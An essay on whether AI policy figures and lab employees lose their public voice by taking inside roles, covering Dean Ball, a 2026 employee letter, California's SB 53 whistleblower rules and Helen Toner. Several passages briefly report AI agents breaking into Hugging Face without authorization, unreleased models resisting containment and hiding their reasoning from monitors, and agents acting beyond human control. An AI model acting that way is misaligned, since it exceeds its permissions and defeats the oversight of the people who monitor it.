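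Some of the distrust is reasonable. OpenAI pays Ball to shape its policy. He had written that he expected no stark disagreements because he and its leaders shared many goals, so readers would see him agree with OpenAI whether or not he was independent. He had also said that he would have to find the right "register" for the role, as he had in government. The choice would be his, but readers can't see a sharper post he decided not to write. No promise about editorial approval can fix this, and Brundage, who knew the problem from the inside, thought the public was right to worry about it.

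Working for OpenAI does not make Ball's arguments false, and readers can compare his new work with his long public record. A careful reader would be very skeptical of an assurance that OpenAI privately handles a risk well, because outsiders can't check it and it benefits the company. The same reader would be less skeptical of a legal argument that anyone can follow, and might give extra weight to an admission that hurts OpenAI. Blanket hostility makes none of these distinctions, and it can drive a writer away even if most readers still trust him.

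Ball has kept publishing on large questions. On 20 August, he launched a blog for his team on OpenAI's website, with a notice that posts give their authors' views, not the company's. In the launch post, *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Ball (2026) argued that advanced AI could let governments raise revenue and use force without their people's cooperation. He also argued that no company or oligopoly should control the economy, a principle that would constrain OpenAI if applied.

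The post also discusses the July incident in which AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Ball wrote that the agents had acted in ways their operators "did not anticipate or authorize", but he did not mention that the operator was OpenAI. Most readers of the blog would have known this, but an outside critic would probably have named the company in the first sentence. In a later personal essay, he described "self-sovereign" AI agents that could earn money and buy their own computing power beyond human control, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Neither piece suggests that OpenAI has stopped him from writing about danger.

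### The July 2026 employee letter

Ball also signed "Pacing the Frontier", the letter that employees of frontier AI companies published on 28 July 2026. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. A copy of the list saved that day, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google.

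The letter is weaker evidence than it first appears that company staff can speak publicly about the dangers of their own work, because their employers agreed with them. Signing it tested an employee's freedom much less than criticising the company would have. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed, and both companies endorsed the letter. Altman said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

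Even with company approval, 267 of the signatories, nearly a quarter, withheld their names. Some may have worried more about strangers online than about their managers, and others may have signed before they knew their employer approved.

The wording was cautious too. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz praised the letter as about the strongest statement that so many important people would have signed. He also quoted a harsher critic, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI. Soares called the letter "softpedaling" and objected that phrases such as "emerging risks" could mean either today's security failures or the end of humanity. Both can be right, because the vague language attracted more signatures and also let each employer endorse the letter without accepting the most alarming reading.

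Some signatories went further in comments beside their names. Swante Scholz of Google worried that his company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe much more likely. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, called it "insane and suicidal" to build AI smarter than humans without knowing how to control it. These comments are better evidence of free speech than the letter, but only 70 people left one.

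Earlier in 2026, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees had challenged their employers more directly. They signed a letter urging both companies to resist US military pressure to loosen restrictions on the use of AI, while the companies were reportedly negotiating an arrangement that Anthropic had rejected, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Large groups can evidently criticise a pending deal, but an employee with an unpopular complaint has less protection because the company can dismiss one person far more easily than a thousand.

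### Anonymous accounts

Employees who don't want to be named can still talk to reporters. Mills drew on more than two dozen sources, inside and outside the companies, for her November account of unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic. The sources said many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. The models had proved difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and some had hidden their reasoning from the people monitoring them. Several employees said executives no longer understood how severe the risks were, and some feared the executives would put profit ahead of safety.

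OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal did not make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. In the replies Mills quoted, neither company addressed the charge that executives were out of touch.

Senior staff were already making the general warning under their own names. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had written in a blog post that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Anthropic's alignment lead wrote on X in September that development was becoming too fast to keep safe. The anonymous sources added detail about particular models and criticism of their own bosses. It is apparently much safer for an employee to say that AI is dangerous than to say that a named executive is making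 it dangerous.

Anonymity removes much of the personal risk but makes the speaker less credible. Readers can't judge an unnamed source's expertise or motives, so they have to trust the reporter, which is easier with two dozen sources than with one. Anonymous disclosure can inform the public, but it doesn't restore the source's public voice, because the source can't answer critics or build a reputation.

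### Whistleblower protection in California

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some AI company employees who report dangers. It bars frontier developers from using contracts or policies to stop a "covered employee" from making certain disclosures, and from retaliating against employees who make them (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The employee may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a covered colleague with power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53's transparency rules.

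Those rules require large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and they prohibit materially misleading statements about such risks. An employee who knows that a published safety claim is false can therefore report it. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that this protection covers all employees, not just the safety team, because an older California law protects any employee who reports a legal violation to the government. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports with officers and directors at least quarterly.

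The protection for reporting dangers that break no law is much narrower. It covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI thinks this probably includes most people whose work relates to safety, but a court could read the phrase to mean only part of the safety team. A policy researcher might be left out. The protection also excludes contractors, whom companies often hire to test models. Early drafts covered contractors and board members, according to the San Francisco Public Press.

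The danger must also amount to a catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as a foreseeable and material risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve an AI that gives expert-level help with weapons such as biological or nuclear ones, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. A cyberattack that a person directs with the model's help falls outside the definition, whatever its scale. An employee whose only concern is that the company is lobbying for a bad bill has nothing to report under SB 53.

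An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, recover legal fees and ask a court for an order against the company. Once the employee shows that reporting contributed to the punishment, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. It is less clear whether employees can also win damages. LawAI believes they can, while Tech Policy Press criticises the law for lacking compensatory and punitive damages. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, a negligible amount for a frontier AI company.

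California's SB 53 does not explicitly protect an employee who warns the public, even when the danger is imminent. It also exempts covered employees' reports from the state's public records law. Starting in January 2027, the attorney general must send the legislature and governor an anonymized, aggregate summary of the reports reviewed each year.

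## Whether inside influence repays the lost voice

People accept publication rules, review duties and distrustful readers because they expect influence in return. They usually assume four things: insiders can change decisions that outsiders can't; the job will last long enough for them to do it; they will be able to speak publicly again afterwards, perhaps to a larger audience; and nobody can have inside influence and a full public voice at once.

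### Changing decisions from inside

Dean Ball's White House job is a good test because he has described it in some detail. In April 2025 he told readers of his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, that he was joining the Office of Science and Technology Policy and could no longer publish regularly. By then he had written 75 essays in 16 months and had more than 7,500 readers. The office's director, Michael Kratsios, had asked him to lead drafting of the AI Action Plan, the administration's main statement of AI policy. The White House published the plan on 23 July, and Ball left on 11 August.

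Ball's *Biography* calls him the plan's "primary staff drafter". Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) also says he primarily drafted it. That profile is hostile, and the group, which tracks corporate influence on government, has no reason to flatter him, but it may have taken the description from him. The plan carries the names of Kratsios, the White House AI adviser David Sacks and Secretary of State Marco Rubio.

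The fullest account of the drafting comes from *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Ball, 2025), a podcast that Ball recorded on his last day. A first draft of the strategy and many of the specific actions was finished by the end of April or early May, a few weeks after he started. He then spent more than two months going through each item with the agencies that would have to carry it out. They corrected technical mistakes, cut some items to fit their staff and budgets, and argued over which agencies would be mentioned. Ball merged their Word documents into one text himself, which he found much harder than writing the first draft.

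He also said that the plan included everything he deeply cared about and pushed for, but that many good ideas from the public comments were left out to keep it short. This is fairly strong evidence for the first premise. Anyone could send the White House a proposal, but Ball was one of the few people who could decide which proposals went in.

Even without Ball, a plan would have appeared, because President Trump had ordered one in January 2025 with a deadline of 180 days. Ball probably deserves much of the credit for its structure and wording, and some for its choice of actions. Outsiders can also change decisions, especially by blocking proposals. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI laws, after state officials and child-safety groups campaigned against it.

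The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) assessed progress on the plan's 103 recommendations as of 27 August 2026. The administration had completed a public output for seven and partly carried out 54. Another nine were in progress, and the public record did not confirm any progress on the remaining 33. Most of the evidence was paperwork, such as guidance, funding announcements and requests for information. There was much less evidence that agencies had trained workers or brought new infrastructure into use.

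The count also can't separate the plan's effects from what agencies would have done anyway. The Energy Department, for example, had identified 16 possible federal sites for data centres before the plan came out. The federal market for computing power that the plan proposed may be a fairer test, because no agency was already building one. The Wilson Center found no sign of that market.

Whitford and Dress (2026), in *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan*, judged that the White House's response to security weaknesses had also veered from the plan. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), two of Ball's senior colleagues were also leaving. Sacks had moved to an outside advisory council by June 2026, and another adviser, Sriram Krishnan, was about to go.

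So Ball's case supports a narrower claim than the first premise: an insider with the right assignment can largely determine what a government document says. Whether the government follows the document depends on people who stay longer than Ball did, and by 80,000 Hours' reasoning, carrying it out is harder than writing it.

### Staying long enough

Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, had even less time. The Commerce Department chose him to run CAISI in April 2026. SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that the administration pushed him out after four days over his ties to Anthropic. The trade publication MeriTalk, citing the *Washington Post*, reports that officials asked him to resign once the White House realised he had worked there. Anthropic was then in a dispute with the Pentagon over its refusal to allow the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models.

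*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a different account from the Commerce Department, which said Burns was still going through onboarding when it selected Chris Fall instead. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. The accounts disagree about whether Burns had started the job, but the department's statement does not contradict the reported reason for dropping him. In either case, he had no time to influence anything.

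Fall resigned three months later. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a new director within weeks (*Scoop*). In November, ABC News reported that the unit still had no permanent leader. Reuters relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the unit's senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to Kratsios and the National Cyber Director (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026).

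Someone considering a senior political post should therefore plan to stay for months rather than years. Career staff usually last longer, as CAISI's analysts did when they kept testing models while directors came and went, but they have less say over what happens to the results. A short stay can still be worthwhile. Ball was in government for about as long as Fall, but he arrived with a single document to write, a deadline set by the president and ideas he had already worked out in public. He warned that White House staff sometimes get 20 minutes to decide a complicated question, so there is little time to develop a view after arriving.

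Burns's case also suggests that some of this risk is predictable. His time at Anthropic was public knowledge, and a candidate with a similar history could ask whether both the department and the White House have approved the appointment before resigning from any position.

### Getting the voice back

Ball returned to writing. In *Know Thyself*, posted on Hyperdimensional on his last day, he said he was leaving mainly because he doubted he was the best person to manage the plan's implementation. He also thought he could do more for AI policy from outside, where he could work "independently and in the open". He had missed readers' feedback and scrutiny, and concluded, "I am, at heart, a writer." He and his wife were also expecting their first child. He said that nobody had pushed him out and that he was not leaving over a disagreement.

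The newsletter soon became weekly again, and Ball joined a think tank, the Foundation for American Innovation. He later taught at Yale Law School and advised several AI policy groups before OpenAI hired him. The headline of Dina (2026), *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*, still defined him by his four months in government. In October 2026 he told a Harvard audience to reject the AI industry's "silent consensus" that machines will inevitably displace humans in running society, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026).

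His voice was probably stronger after the White House than before it, but it is hard to tell how much the job helped, because interest in AI policy was growing so quickly that a good newsletter would have gained readers anyway. He also could no longer discuss some things. He told Frazier and colleagues that he could repeat what he himself had said in internal discussions but not what others had said. He would not predict what the White House would do about overriding state AI laws, because he had taken part in some of those conversations, though readers would have especially valued his knowledge of that subject.

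Ball also left on excellent terms. Dille, reporting for MeriTalk, quotes Kratsios as calling the administration fortunate to have Ball outside government helping to "turn the President's vision into reality". An official who resigned in protest could not expect such praise, so Ball's easy return is weak evidence of how that official would fare.

James C. Thomson had a much less happy experience working on East Asia at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966, while the United States was going to war in Vietnam. He and several colleagues came to doubt the war. In *How Could Vietnam Happen?*, an essay for the *Atlantic*, Thomson (1968) asked why their doubts had made so little difference.

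Part of Thomson's answer was what he called the "effectiveness" trap. An official's effectiveness is the mixture of skill, style and connections that gets other people to listen. To protect it, the official gives way on today's issue to keep influence for a later one. But the same reasoning applies when the later issue arrives, so the official may never use the influence. This reasoning also discourages resignation, because leaving gives up even a small chance of preventing something bad. Thomson saw this in rich and famous men whose place in history was secure, so worry about their careers can't fully explain it.

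Colleagues made it comfortable for dissenters to stay. Thomson's boss called him "my favorite dove". George Ball, the under secretary of state, became the in-house devil's advocate on Vietnam. He would argue against escalation and feel he had done his duty, the others would feel they had listened, and the escalation would go ahead. Thomson conceded that matters might have gotten worse faster if Ball had kept quiet or left earlier.

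Doubters also had to defend the war to the public, because their superiors thought they would be good at calming other doubters. Thomson had to prepare the White House pamphlet *Why Vietnam*. He asked for a question mark at the end of the title but didn't get one. This was worse than public silence, because he was using his skill as a writer to defend a policy he had come to distrust.

Thomson regained his public voice, and his years inside gave the essay details and authority that few outside critics could match. But the essay appeared in April 1968, three years after the United States sent large numbers of ground troops to Vietnam. When a decision is hard to reverse, even well-informed criticism is much less useful after it has been made.

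The sociologist Ezra Vogel made the best reply to Thomson a few months later. He and Jon Livingston argued over whether academics should have spoken out, in letters printed as part of a dispute about the CIA's presence at Harvard (*A 'Moral Purity' Trap?*, Livingston and Vogel, 1968). Livingston thought the wish to keep influence had paralysed academics. Vogel answered that there was also a "moral purity" trap, in which people keep a clean conscience and accomplish little else. He asked whether the resignations of Thomson and other officials had changed anything, and wrote that scholars had failed to change the policy from outside as well as from inside.

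Vogel is right that an insider's failure doesn't prove that an outsider would have succeeded. But this doesn't answer Thomson's complaint, which is about people who saved their influence and never used it. The trap he describes doesn't include officials who argued hard and lost.

Dean Ball left after four months, before this could become much of a problem for him, but his advice to future White House staff shows how it might arise. He told them that they represent the president and must be willing to carry out policies they disagree with. That fairly describes a political appointee's duty, but an official who regards silence as a duty has little reason to ask whether it is still achieving anything.

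### Having both

For about two years, Helen Toner had both inside influence and a public voice. She joined the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI in 2021 while working at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which publishes research on AI policy. In October 2023 she co-wrote *Decoding Intentions*, a paper about how governments and companies can make their promises believable by taking steps that they would suffer for reversing. One case study, which was unflattering to OpenAI, described how the release of ChatGPT had pushed competitors to hurry and credited Anthropic for holding back its own chatbot.

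Altman complained to Toner about the paper. The *New York Times* reported that he told colleagues any criticism from a board member carried a lot of weight, and that the paper was dangerous to OpenAI while federal regulators were investigating the company. Toner defended it as academic analysis. By her account, Altman then misled other directors to try to remove her. On 17 November the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. Toner gave up her seat.

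Toner has said that the directors were already discussing whether to dismiss Altman when the dispute over the paper began, so the paper did not cause all of this. Still, her case is good evidence that it is hard to have both inside influence and a public voice. Her job as a director was to oversee the chief executive, and no manager at OpenAI had to approve her research, so she was freer to publish than any employee. The paper was long and academic, and Altman would probably have ignored it if it had come from someone outside his board. He objected to her criticism because her position gave it more force.

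Keeping a public voice is even harder in the White House. Ball said that a staffer who tried out policy ideas in public, as he likes to do, would cause incidents and probably lose the job. But the terms of his later job at OpenAI let him publish without approval, and many government scientists publish research as part of their work. People inside can usually keep some of their public voice, so it is useful to ask how much a particular role allows.

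### A break-even calculation

A little algebra shows how these considerations combine. Let *v* be the value of a year of public work, *k* the share of that work a person can continue inside, and *i* the value of a year of inside work. *F* is the one-off loss from moving, including any lasting restrictions, and *B* is the lasting gain from having done the job, such as contacts, knowledge or a finished document.

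Each year inside adds *i* and takes away the public work that the person can no longer do, which is worth (1 − *k*)*v*. The job has paid for itself after *T* years, where

*T* = (*F* − *B*) / (*i* − (1 − *k*)*v*)

provided the denominator is positive.

Suppose *v* = 10, *k* = 0.2, *i* = 12, *F* = 6 and *B* = 2. These numbers are invented, and any consistent unit will do. The person loses 8 units of public work a year and gains 12 of inside work, so each year inside is worth 4 more than a year outside. The net one-off cost is also 4, so *T* is one year, which is longer than Ball, Burns or Fall stayed.

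| Change to the example | Time to break even |
|---|---|
| None | 1 year |
| No public work inside (*k* = 0) | 2 years |
| Inside work worth 9 a year, not 12 | 4 years |
| Lasting review duty raises *F* to 16 | 3.5 years |
| Finished document raises *B* to 6 | As soon as the document is finished |

The result is very sensitive to *i*. Overestimating the value of inside work by a third, at 12 instead of 9, means breaking even takes four times as long as expected. If *i* is below 8, each year inside is worse than a year outside. Candidates also know less about *i* than about any of the other numbers, and much of what they hear about it comes from people who want to hire them.

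Finishing an important document can justify a short stay. Someone who leaves after four months has gained about 1.3 units from the work itself. With the original *B* of 2, they are 2.7 units behind, but if they finish a document that raises *B* to 6, they are 1.3 ahead. Someone who loses the job after four days, with no lasting gain, is down almost the full 6 units.

Sometimes it's best to leave once the document is finished. Suppose the document produces lasting gains worth 9, but this person's ordinary inside work is worth only 5 a year. They are 2 units ahead if they leave after four months, but that gain is gone if they stay for a year. Ball gave a similar reason for leaving. He thought he was very well suited to drafting the plan, but would do only "a b plus job" of implementing it and could do more good by writing.

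A lasting review duty instead lengthens the time needed to break even. Suppose a clearance requires a person to submit manuscripts for review for life, and they lose one unit a year to delays and abandoned essays for the ten years after they leave the job. That adds 10 to *F*, so they would need to stay three and a half years, rather than one, to break even.

Thomson's essay gives good reason to doubt the formula's assumption that a year inside is worth the same whenever it happens. His colleagues thought that staying silent now would give them influence later. If that influence never comes, the real *i* is much lower than they expected, and it can be negative for someone who spends the year writing pamphlets for a bad policy.

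### Missing cases

There are too few cases to replace the invented numbers with real ones, and most accounts come from the people involved. On the day he left colleagues he admired, Ball described the drafting process as mostly friendly. An official whose proposal he rejected might describe it differently. Toner and Altman disagree about what happened between them, and most of what the public knows about Burns comes from unnamed sources.

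The sample is also biased toward people who left and wrote about their experience, because people who stay inside and say nothing leave little record. Some of those who stayed may have prevented serious mistakes, in which case the known cases would understate the value of inside work. Others may have spent twenty years protecting influence they never used, which would make the known cases overstate it, and nobody knows which group is larger.

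Vogel's best example of useful insiders was the CIA's analysts, who he thought had come closer than anyone else to making the government see that its Vietnam policy was absurd. He knew this only from friends in Washington. The Pentagon Papers, a secret official history that Daniel Ellsberg leaked to the press in 1971, later showed that the analysts had been pessimistic and that presidents had escalated the war anyway.
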